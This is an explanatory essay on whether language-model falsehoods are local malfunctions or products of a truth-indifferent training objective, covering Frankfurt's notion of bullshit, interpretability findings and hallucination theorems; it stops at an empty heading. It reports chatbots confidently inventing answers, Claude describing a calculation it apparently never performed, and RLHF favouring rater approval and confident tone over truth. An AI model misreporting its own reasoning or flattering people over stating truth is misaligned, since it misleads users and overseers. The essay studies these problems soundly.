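# Are language model falsehoods local malfunctions or symptoms of a truth-indifferent objective?

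## The two readings and what each predicts

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they also produce falsehoods that read just like the correct answers. On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked these three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials don't match. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong (the paper's expansion is the Production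 Guild of Great Britain), and none of the chatbots said it didn't know.

On the malfunction reading, a model's falsehoods are local failures of machinery that otherwise tracks truth. On the indifference reading, falsehoods and truths come from the same process, and training did nothing to make that process treat them differently. An engineer who accepts the malfunction reading will look for the faulty part, while one who accepts the indifference reading will want to change what training rewards or check the output against something outside the model.

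### How a model produces a sentence

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals and punctuation marks. Given a string of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. For example, after "The cat sat on the", it gives some probability to "mat", some to "banana" and some to "aardvark" (Goldstein and Levinstein, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2026). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust in two stages.

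The first stage is pretraining. Developers feed the model the start of an existing text, see how much probability it put on the token that really came next, and nudge the weights so that this token would get more. The penalty for a single prediction is

−log p(next token | preceding tokens),

which is zero if the model put all its probability on the right token and grows without limit as that probability shrinks. Training minimises the average penalty over an enormous body of text. Suppose the text includes a web page with the wrong birthday for some minor politician. The penalty falls when the model predicts the wrong date, because the wrong date is what comes next on the page. Nothing marks the page as mistaken, either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes the point that pretraining text carries no true/false labels.

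Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on sample instructions with good answers. They often then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people, or a model of their preferences, rate answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Some rewards are automatic, as when a program checks the answer to a sum. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) warns against picturing post-training as a removable filter over a neutral core, because it changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge.

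When somebody asks the finished chatbot a question, software uses the model's probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. This process is called sampling, and the user sees only one sample, not the probabilities that produced it. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong. Each would have looked like a fact on its own, and a user would have had to ask again to see that the answers varied.

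### Errors, lies, hallucinations and bullshit

An error is any wrong output, including a misspelling or a miscounted letter. To lie, a speaker must believe a statement is false and want the listener to believe it. A person who sincerely misremembers a date has made an error but has not lied. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, imagines a machine counterpart to the liar, a model that assesses whether its possible outputs are true and releases only the ones it finds false.

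A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood produced by a language model. Most researchers use the word for the output, whatever its cause, although it suggests a disorder of perception. Bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Fisher's example is a visiting politician who credits a town's charm to its people without knowing or caring whether that is so.

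What the politician says may happen to be true and still be bullshit, because bullshit is defined by how it is produced. A hallucination, by contrast, is false by definition. So if the PGGB answers were bullshit, a chatbot's correct answer about the capital of France may be bullshit too. Defenders of the indifference reading accept this consequence, while defenders of the malfunction reading think it shows that the argument is flawed.

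The PGGB answers are clearly hallucinations. Calling them lies would require evidence that the models represented the answers as false, and calling them bullshit would require some knowledge of the process that produced them.

### Each reading at its strongest

The malfunction reading claims only that the finished model contains a mechanism that separates what it has learned from what it hasn't, that this mechanism usually works, and that hallucinations happen when it fails. This could be true even if nobody trained the model on truth. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports what looks like such a mechanism in the company's model Claude. By default, a circuit makes Claude decline to answer for lack of information. When a question concerns somebody well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal suppresses the refusal and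 the model answers. For an unknown name, "Michael Batkin", the refusal stands. If a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, the signal can still suppress the refusal, and the model makes something up. Anthropic calls this a "misfire", which is consistent with the malfunction reading.

"Malfunction" also implies a function. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that because the designers intended the model to answer queries with true sentences, doing so is its proper function, and a false sentence is a failure in the strict sense. This seems a fair account of the word, but it does not show that the model has any mechanism for producing true sentences, since designers can intend something that their training procedure never measures.

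The indifference reading is compatible with chatbots often being right. "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" far more often than "Berlin" does, as Fisher notes, so a system that only continues text in likely ways will get capitals right. On this view, the same procedure that produces "Paris" produces "Perfect Guard Group Buy" when the training text offers no common continuation.

The malfunction reading also has trouble explaining falsehoods that come from succeeding at the training objective. *Truthful AI* (2021) distinguished these from falsehoods that come from failing at it, such as arithmetic slips by GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, which larger models would probably correct. But GPT-3 also repeated common misconceptions, and gave answers that suited the usual context of a question instead of the actual one, such as naming "Main Street" to somebody in Oxford. A better text predictor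 makes more of these errors because they come from matching what people write, so they aren't malfunctions. *TruthfulQA* (2021) is built on the same idea and tests models with questions that the standard training objective gives them no incentive to answer correctly.

Researchers disagree about how much of this survives post-training. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) conjectured that next-word prediction shapes the basic nature of these models more than later tuning does, because it takes up much more of the training. *The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further and argues that RLHF makes things no better, because it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, and "truth carries no gradient". That is too sweeping as a claim about all post-training. The reward depends partly on truth when a rater looks up a date and marks down a wrong answer, or when a program checks a sum. The defensible claim is that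 training on approval will favour approval over truth where the two diverge.

### Objective, mechanism and output

"Indifferent to truth" can describe the training objective, the trained mechanism or the output, and much of the disagreement comes from conflating the three.

The pretraining objective has no term for truth. Whether a post-training objective has one depends on the reward. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) similarly argue in *AI assertion* that a model that has only been pretrained does not produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, though one fine-tuned for "correctness" may.

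At the level of mechanism, the question is whether the model computes something that tracks truth and uses it in answering. Fisher defines "mindless bullshitting" at this level, as responding to a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing the content for truth or falsity. This definition requires no claims about the system's attitudes. Fisher concludes that language models can bullshit in this sense but need not, if something checks their answers before release.

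The output-level test is whether a model's statements vary with what it represents as true. A model might represent the right answer but state a different one that its raters prefer. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a "Bullshit Index" to measure indifference to truth in models' statements, and finds that RLHF is associated with more indifference, including more paltering (misleading people with true statements).

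None of these answers settles the others. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares the step from objective to mechanism with the gene's-eye view in biology, which explains organisms by the success of their genes and leaves out much of what the organisms do. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its score depended only on how well it predicted the next move. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Using only the activations, the probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. So a mechanism can track something the objective leaves out, in this case the state of the board, if tracking it helps with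 prediction.

It is less clear how far this carries over to truth. The state of an Othello board determines which moves are legal, but the state of the world constrains what people write much more loosely. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the internal features of pretrained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward human beliefs rather than the world. Belief and truth agree on most questions, so an experimenter has to use questions where they differ to tell which one a model represents.

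The inference fails in the other direction too. A test that gives a point for each correct answer and nothing for "I don't know" scores answers by whether they are true, yet the best strategy is still to guess. In OpenAI's example, a model asked for someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it names a random date, and no chance if it declines to answer.

A few outputs are also not enough to identify the mechanism. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such event, but ChatGPT produced an account of a countryside visit in the summer of 1992, including photographers and a good-natured smile. In November the same prompt produced a reply that no such incident was on record. Chance in the sampling could explain the difference. The new reply made it look as though the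 system had begun to check its answers, but Fisher then heard that other users were still getting invented versions.

If the two levels are kept separate, each reading can be right about different falsehoods, even in the same model. Anthropic found the misfiring refusal circuit in Claude, and in the same research asked Claude for the cosine of a large number. Claude gave an answer and described a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one inside the model. Anthropic called this bullshitting, in Frankfurt's sense. Anthropic's tools capture only part of what the model computes, so the missing calculation is weaker evidence than the visible misfire. In the PGGB case, the text of the three answers fits either reading.

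### What each reading predicts

The table takes each reading in a fairly pure form. Many researchers hold something in between.

| Evidence | Malfunction reading | Indifference reading |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence signals | Confidence is usually low when the model is about to state a falsehood; confident falsehoods are exceptions with a cause one can find. | Confidence follows how predictable an answer is as text, so popular myths score as high as facts. |
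| Internal representations of truth | Probes find a true/false distinction that holds across topics, and the model uses it in answering. | Probes find plausibility or common belief; any truth signal breaks down on new topics or has no effect on answers. |
| Knowledge that goes unstated | Many falsehoods occur although the right answer is recoverable from inside the model. | Most falsehoods fill a gap where there is nothing to recover; the exceptions follow what raters like to hear. |
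| Unanswerable questions | The model mostly abstains, and its inventions cluster where recognition goes wrong, as with half-familiar names. | The model answers as fluently as ever, except on the kinds of question where training rewarded abstention. |
| Changing the reward | A little training brings out a distinction the model already draws, and the gain spreads to new subjects. | Falsehoods rise and fall with whatever the reward pays for, and gains stay close to the training examples. |
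| Repairs that should work | Correcting the faulty circuit, or reading the internal signal and acting on it. | New training objectives and scoring rules, and outside checks such as document search. |

Some of these rows, including the one on confidence, distinguish the two readings less well than they seem to. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are correct. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining by itself pushes a model toward a form of calibration, even though the training objective makes no reference to truth. A defender of the indifference reading can therefore accept that models are calibrated, but would find it harder to accept a model with high confidence in facts and low confidence in equally popular myths. Poor calibration in a finished chatbot is also ambiguous. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes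 it to post-training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. One can describe this as damage to a working part, or as a model adapting to a reward that gives no credit for expressing doubt.

Unstated knowledge can also support either reading. If a model encodes the right answer but outputs a wrong one, its mechanism tracks truth to that extent, which favours the malfunction reading. Yet its output doesn't match what it represents, which is indifference at the level of the output. The cause of the mismatch matters, because a fault in retrieving the answer supports the malfunction reading, while a reward for pleasing people supports the indifference reading.

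Counting a model's falsehoods does little to show which reading is right. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that o4-mini answered 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini to only 26%, because the newer model abstained on 52% and the older one on 1%. Training may have brought out an existing ability to recognise gaps in knowledge, or it may have taught a new habit of abstaining. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show which happened. An informative experiment would start from one model, change only the reward, and then test the model on topics that the new training left out.

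A successful repair may not show which reading is right. Lin cites a result in which giving GPT-4 retrieved documents raised its factual accuracy on the FreshQA test by between 32.6% and 49.0%. This kind of repair follows from the indifference reading, but the model's weights didn't change, and the documents would also have helped a model with a sound but incomplete store of facts.

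## The philosophical argument that chatbots are indifferent to truth

The best-known defence of the view that chatbots are indifferent to truth is *ChatGPT is bullshit*, which Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, published in June 2024. They argue that ChatGPT's falsehoods are bullshit, not lies or hallucinations, and that its true statements are bullshit too. They take the concept of bullshit from Frankfurt, and much of the criticism concerns which parts of his account they kept.

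### Frankfurt's account of bullshit

Frankfurt published *On Bullshit* as an essay in 1986 and as a short book in 2005. He defines bullshit as statements made without attention to whether they are true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it. Frankfurt thought this indifference made bullshit a greater threat to truth than lying.

Fisher breaks the account into four conditions, following a summary by the philosopher Andreas Stokke. A bullshitter doesn't care whether her statement is true, and doesn't care what her audience believes. She does intend to deceive the audience into thinking she isn't bullshitting. Finally, she isn't lying, since Frankfurt treats lying and bullshitting as incompatible.

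Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's claim that a bullshitter may deceive nobody about the facts, but necessarily tries to deceive people about "his enterprise", meaning what he is doing when he speaks. For example, when a student who hasn't done the reading talks confidently in a seminar, the others assume he is reporting what he learned, but he is only trying to sound prepared.

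The student may happen to be right. Frankfurt, quoted in indi.ca's *How ChatGPT Is A Bullshit Artist*, compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing. What is wrong with it is "how it was made". If the comparison holds for chatbots, checking their answers against the facts won't show whether they are bullshitting.

### The argument by cases

The speakers in some of Frankfurt's own examples don't seem to be deceiving anyone about what they are doing. Fania Pascal told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog, and it is hard to believe she was trying to mislead him about her knowledge of injured dogs. Advertisers who associate cigarettes with brave cowboys don't expect anyone to think they believe in the association. Hicks and colleagues therefore distinguish hard bullshit, where the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what he is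 doing, from soft bullshit, where he lacks that intention and is just unconcerned with the truth.

Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit runs roughly as follows:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it has none.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they follow its design. Its developers built it to produce text that people can't tell from human writing, so it still does not intend to convey truths.
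4. A speaker that does not intend to convey truths is indifferent to the truth of what it says, and soft bullshit requires nothing more.

Hicks and colleagues accept that likely text is often true, because people write truths more often than chance would predict. But they argue that good human bullshit also contains plenty of truth, which helps make it convincing.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater are more cautious about whether ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead. They argue that training resembles artificial selection, which gives things functions, and that ChatGPT's function is to come across as an ordinary conversational partner. If having that kind of function counts as having an intention, ChatGPT intends to mislead people about what it is. They admit that this argument depends on contested views about minds, but the claim that ChatGPT is indifferent to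 truth does not depend on it.

### Can something without a mind be indifferent?

Step 2 relies entirely on the absence of an intention to convey truths. A rock lacks that intention too, and Hicks and colleagues say it would be absurd to call rocks bullshitters. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock or a book, produces text itself and appears to perform speech acts independently of its makers and users.

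That deals with rocks, but an actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to the truth of the lines and isn't bullshitting, as Routledge (2025) points out in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*. Routledge argues that Frankfurt's concept requires an ulterior motive and loses its moral force without one. Hicks and colleagues could reply that actors don't assert their lines. Wyatt's *Output first* interprets them as applying "bullshit" only to assertions, since questions aren't true or false and they presumably wouldn't call every question bullshit. But philosophers disagree about whether chatbots assert anything.

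Fisher argues that if chatbots have no intentions, they aren't speakers, and so can't be indifferent to the truth of what they say. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but neither has said anything, because saying something normally takes an intention. Hicks and colleagues partly answer this in a footnote, where they say that even if the outputs strictly mean nothing, people can still talk about them as though they expressed propositions.

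Fisher's notion of mindless bullshitting avoids this problem because it concerns procedure, namely whether information that would confirm or refute the content constrains the model's output. The definition covers only responses to fact-seeking prompts, so it excludes scripts, fiction, and the apologies that *Chatbot apologies* (2025) discusses. Nobody expects an apology to track truth as an assertion should, so Frankfurt's charge, strictly read, doesn't apply to a chatbot's "I'm sorry".

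Fisher's example of a check is ChatGPT passing a question about the distance between two cities to Wolfram|Alpha, a program that calculates the answer from their coordinates. The check doesn't have to be reliable. By Fisher's standard, a chatbot that looks up a claim in an unreliable source and repeats the source's mistake isn't bullshitting, just as a person who sincerely repeats a false belief isn't.

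It is harder to say what counts as a check inside the model. Fisher assumes that ordinary next-word generation involves no assessment of truth, "as far as we know". But Claude's refusal circuit seems to check whether the model has information about a subject, though that isn't quite the same as checking whether a sentence is true. So Fisher's conclusion that models can bullshit but don't have to depends partly on what researchers find inside them.

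Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, retains Frankfurt's full account and concludes that critics have been too quick to apply it. Chatbot output may resemble bullshit, but chatbots lack the aims that Frankfurt attributes to bullshitters. *Machine Bullshit*, by contrast, treats the AI systems it scores with its Bullshit Index as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. Tigard's objection is a good one against the claim that chatbots produce hard bullshit, but when applied to soft bullshit it mostly restates a condition that Hicks and colleagues deliberately dropped.

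A reliable machine with no mind is a more damaging case for step 2. One example would be a weather station that announces "It is raining" whenever its sensor gets wet. It has no intentions, it produces meaningful sentences without anyone's help, and people take them as statements of fact. By steps 2 and 4 it is a soft bullshitter, even though its announcements depend on the rain. On Fisher's definition it isn't, because the sensor constrains the output. Hicks and colleagues could reply that engineers built the station to convey truths, whereas nobody built ChatGPT to do so. This reply seems right, but it means that a lack of intentions isn't enough to make a machine a soft bullshitter, so the argument depends on the claim about design.

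### From design to tracking

A system trained for something other than truth might still track truth. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that because pretraining minimises prediction error, a language model only predicts tokens and so can't have capacities such as reasoning. The inference is flawed because post-training optimises the model for other things, and because the objective that shaped a system doesn't completely describe what the system does.

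Natural selection shows how an objective that doesn't include truth can still produce accurate perception. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it produced eyes because an animal that sees where the cliff edge is tends to live longer than one that doesn't. As in the Othello experiment, the resulting mechanism tracks something the objective leaves out, because tracking it helps meet the objective.

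Selection also leaves errors in place where accuracy brings no advantage. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in a pond are mostly flies, but it will also snap at a pellet. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the frog has misrepresented the pellet as a fly or correctly detected a small dark moving thing. A language model that repeats a popular myth raises much the same question.

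The analogy is limited, though, because pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote, true or false, whereas an animal that misjudges a cliff falls off it whatever other animals believe. Natural selection shows that something not designed for truth can still track it, but it doesn't show that language models do.

Routledge compares chatbots to a compass. The needle responds to the Earth's magnetic field, not to geographic north, but it still helps people find geographic north. In Routledge's view, likely text points to true text in the same indirect way, and its accuracy as a guide depends on training data and fine-tuning.

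Hicks and colleagues don't deny this, but they say that where ChatGPT tracks truth it does so "indirectly, and incidentally". "Indirectly" fits the compass well enough, but "incidentally" is doubtful. If training strengthened a mechanism because it got facts right, and getting facts right made the next token easier to predict, then accuracy would be part of the reason the mechanism exists.

On one standard theory, this would make accuracy the mechanism's function. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, so pumping blood is their function. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, draws on Wright and on Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who tie an artefact's function to the plan for using it that designers pass on to users. If a company offers a chatbot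 as a source of answers, Houkes and Vermaas's theory would also make answering correctly a function of the chatbot, whatever its training objective.

Neither theory shows that the chatbot performs this function well. But Hicks and colleagues themselves appeal to functions that arise from selection when they argue that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. If training can give ChatGPT the function of seeming like a person, it can also give some part of ChatGPT the function of getting facts right. Whether it did is an empirical question.

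### The same process for truths and falsehoods

Hicks and colleagues' objection to the word "hallucination" is the part of their argument that bears most directly on the malfunction reading. They say that ChatGPT does not depart from its usual process when it produces a falsehood. It predicts the next token in every case, and "the very same process" occurs when the output happens to be true. They also reject "confabulation", the journalist Benj Edwards's alternative, partly because it suggests that the model fills gaps only when it goes wrong.

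They are right at the level of sampling tokens, but a description that general would also fit instruments that nobody considers indifferent to truth. A mercury thermometer works by thermal expansion both when it reads correctly and when a bubble in the column makes it read two degrees too high. The wrong reading is still a malfunction, because readings normally follow the temperature and a specific fault broke that connection.

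The argument doesn't work even for human hallucination. Hicks and colleagues mention disjunctivists, philosophers who hold that seeing and hallucinating are different kinds of state. Other philosophers think both involve the same kind of experience, but they don't conclude that vision is indifferent to what is there.

The indifference reading is supported only if true and false answers come from the same process within the network, since two questions can pass through the same network and activate different parts of it. If Anthropic's analysis of the misfiring refusal circuit is right, the false answer in that case was produced differently from a true one. There may be no such difference in another model or on another kind of question, and the architecture alone doesn't show whether there is.

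### Are correct answers bullshit too?

Hicks and colleagues accept that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right. This seems less odd given Frankfurt's comparison of bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be flawless and still be fake because of how it was made. Similarly, someone who looks at a stopped clock at the right moment reads the correct time but has no reason to trust the clock.

Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, also calls chatbots bullshitters, and holds that their errors aren't defects, since the systems are working as intended. Landes then explains what bullshit means for a listener. Suppose a friend likes to pass for an insomniac and always understates how long he slept. If he claims three hours, a listener who knows his habit can infer that he slept longer. But if he has no idea how long he slept and picked three because it sounded low, the listener can't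 infer anything about his sleep.

Applied to chatbots, this claim is testable and appears to be false. Even o4-mini's poor score on SimpleQA is far above what someone would get by naming people and dates at random. The model's answer is therefore some evidence about the truth, unlike the answer of Landes's sleepless friend. This result doesn't contradict Hicks and colleagues, because they allow a bullshitter to be more accurate than chance, but their sense of "bullshitter" is then weaker than Landes's. Landes's advice to use chatbots for things one can check, such as whether a piece of code runs, is sensible in either sense of the word.

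Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) think it is wrong to call every output bullshit. According to Wyatt, they accept that language models produce some bullshit but want to identify it by flaws in the output, such as falsity, exaggeration or pseudo-profundity. They also object that a human bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't, whereas it is highly contentious whether a language model could care at all.

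Wyatt considers two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five articles on deflationary theories of truth, none of which exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds serious flaws that its author had missed. People would naturally call the list bullshit and the review helpful, but the soft definition counts both as bullshit. Wyatt suggests that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. On this view, a system is bullshitting when it runs a process that produces bullshit more often than not.

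Wyatt's sense of "bullshit" is closer to how people use the word, but it concerns whether an assertion furthers inquiry, not whether the speaker cares about truth. A reference book with a misprinted date may also fail to further the inquiry of a reader who wanted that date, but nobody would conclude that its editors didn't care. A true assertion can also be bullshit. Wyatt borrows an example from Florian Cova in which a French waiter describes sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The name has some connection to what is on the plate, but it is still bullshit. A defender of the malfunction reading could accept that language models produce bullshit in Wyatt's sense, because this leaves open whether the process behind it tracks truth, which Wyatt treats as a separate question.

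### Rewards for correctness and for approval

Hicks and colleagues describe training as next-word prediction, with feedback on whether the prediction was right. This description was already incomplete for the ChatGPT of 2024, which had gone through RLHF. They mention OpenAI's plan to train models in step-by-step reasoning, but doubt that it will completely solve the problem, and add that the result may be "some broader form of AI" instead of a large language model. If they defend their thesis by excluding such systems, it no longer applies to the chatbots people use.

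Step 3 says that developers built the system to be convincing rather than accurate. This is no longer entirely true if developers reward correct answers. Gunkel and Coghlan object that models tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it.

A defender could answer that training still rewards only what passes the check, and passing a check isn't the same as being true. This matters when the check is faulty, but the same reasoning would imply that eyes don't detect cliffs, since natural selection rewarded only survival and reproduction. A better defence is that checks cover only some subjects. A program can check a sum, but nobody checks most answers about obscure people or acronyms. A model could remain indifferent to truth on those subjects even if training has made it track truth in arithmetic. This defence replaces the claim that bullshitting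 belongs to the nature of language models with a claim about particular subjects, which experimenters can test.

*The Polite Liar* traces the indifference to RLHF rather than pretraining. It calls communication bullshit when the reward for impressing an audience, rather than the evidence, determines how firmly the speaker asserts something. This doesn't require a mind. The paper argues that a model learns to sound sure because raters mark down "I don't know". In one of its examples, from October 2024, a commercial model gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that it had no real-time access, it apologised and said it couldn't provide the current time.

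The paper takes this as a sign that honesty has to be prompted. But the user had just supplied the correction, so the apology may show only that the model agrees with people who challenge it. One could test this by challenging a correct answer. If the model apologised as readily, its apology about Tokyo would be no evidence that it had recognised its own limits.

A second example in the paper separates what a model computes from how it words its answers. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 70% confidence in each of 50 answers but states them all without qualification. A user who trusts them will be wrong about 30% of the time. The model has a signal that tracks its own reliability, but its wording doesn't reflect that signal. The case fits both the local-malfunction reading and the truth-indifference reading, since the fault lies in a specific place and a reward for sounding sure may have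 caused it.

The paper's remedy is to reward justified confidence instead of fluency. If that could work, indifference comes from the reward and developers can train it away. This is a weaker claim than the one Hicks and colleagues make.

### Which parts of the dispute are verbal

Some of the disagreement is about the word "bullshit" and would remain even if everybody knew exactly how a chatbot had produced an answer. Tigard and Routledge could still say that the answer wasn't bullshit because there was no motive behind it, and Hicks and colleagues could still say that it was, because no motive is necessary. Gunkel and Coghlan would need to read the answer before deciding. *Chatbot apologies* likewise says that whether a chatbot's apologies are bullshit in a technical sense depends on what people decide to mean by the word.

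The choice of word may still have consequences. Hicks and colleagues believe that "hallucination" misleads policymakers and leads engineers to connect models to better sources, an approach they think has mostly failed. Routledge argues that "bullshit" is counterproductive in universities because it encourages bans and attempts to catch offenders, and proposes narrower terms such as "botsplaining" for confident but baseless explanations. Researchers could test these empirical claims by describing model falsehoods to different groups in different words and comparing what each group then trusts or recommends.

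The argument by cases would apply equally to a chatbot that had no intentions and never made a mistake, so it doesn't help answer the empirical questions about the models. One is whether anything inside a model distinguishes a fact from an equally common myth. Another is whether a process that works when the model answers correctly fails when it invents an answer. A third is whether rewarding accuracy on questions developers can check also improves answers to questions they can't.

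## What the training objective implies in theory

Kalai and colleagues prove that next-token prediction pushes a model toward stating falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same kind of training can lead a small model to represent whether its input text is true. The two results are compatible because a model can represent truth without using that representation to choose true outputs.

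### From recognising falsehoods to producing them

Kalai and colleagues start with a classification task they call the "Is-It-Valid" problem. The task is to label each statement in a set as valid or as an error. Half the statements come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random.

Nobody trains language models to classify statements as valid or as errors, but any language model can be used this way. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and otherwise labels it an error. For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364.

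The first theorem links the two tasks:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement sampled from the model is false. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from distributional calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model puts on above-threshold statements and those statements' share of the training text.

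The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. One is accepting a false statement because the model generates it with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the statements being classified, so accepting one adds that much to the misclassification rate. The model's probability of generating it is more than twice that amount.

If some true statements fall below the threshold and make up a share b of the training text, they add b/2 to the misclassification rate, because training text is half the pile. Doubling that gives b. If δ is small, the model also puts roughly b of its probability on statements below the threshold. Little of this can go to true statements, because there are only |V| of them and each one below the threshold gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

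For example, a model with no information about somebody's birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one, and its misclassification rate is one half. With δ at zero, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

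The theorem is useful because statisticians already know a lot about why classifiers fail. Sometimes there is no pattern to learn, as with birthdays, and sometimes the model can't represent the pattern. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model assigns "her mind" the same probability after each, and likewise "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

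Kalai and colleagues put letter-counting mistakes in this second group, since language models process tokens rather than letters. The malfunction reading fits such errors well because a correct rule exists, the training text supports it, and a better-designed model would follow it.

### Why distributional calibration error is small

If δ were large, the theorem would imply nothing. For example, a model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but its δ is close to 1 because it puts all its probability on a response that makes up only a small part of the training text. A small δ doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a model that spreads its probability evenly over every statement has a δ of zero and has learned nothing.

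Pretraining tends to remove a large δ. Suppose a model puts 60% of its probability on above-threshold statements, but these make up 70% of the training text, so δ is ten percentage points. Multiplying the probabilities of all these statements by a number slightly above 1, and shrinking the others to keep the total at 1, would reduce the average penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that the size of the penalty's slope with respect to this multiplier equals δ. If training has reached a minimum, the slope is zero, and so is δ.

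This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training has come close to a minimum of the loss. Both assumptions seem reasonable for a large pretrained model, but neither is guaranteed to hold after post-training, which optimises something else. Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has learned not to hallucinate to have poor distributional calibration, as the "I don't know" model does. The theorem therefore describes the pretrained model and doesn't set a minimum error rate for a post-trained model such as ChatGPT.

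### Facts that appear once

To calculate an error rate from the theorem, we need to know how often the classifier fails. For facts without a pattern, this depends on how many are missing from the training data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this kind of number. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

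Kalai and colleagues apply this estimate to questions. In their model of arbitrary facts, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a fixed list, and each training example either gives that answer or abstains. A singleton is a question whose answer appears in exactly one training example. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

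error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". The term with N in it allows for bad luck in which examples the training data happened to include.

In the main text, Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The full theorem gives a slightly lower minimum, and with little data it gives no useful minimum. The table uses a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and a δ of zero.

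| Training examples | Allowance for sampling luck | Lower bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | None (the formula gives −70.8%) |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

The bound rises above zero only at about 330,000 examples. With ten billion examples, it can hardly be improved. In their supplementary proofs, Kalai and colleagues describe a model with a δ of zero that memorises every answer in its training data. For any other question, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate is no higher than just under 20%.

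This memorising model gets every singleton right. All its errors are about people whose birthdays were missing from the training data, and the number of singletons matters only because it indicates how many such people there are. A real network may also fail to reproduce a fact that appeared once in its training data, which would add to its errors.

More examples of people admitting ignorance would not fix this, because people write "I don't know" when they themselves don't know something, and an obituary's writer usually knows the dead person's birthday. A model that matches the text will abstain as often as the writers did, regardless of which facts the model has stored.

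### Testing the singleton bound

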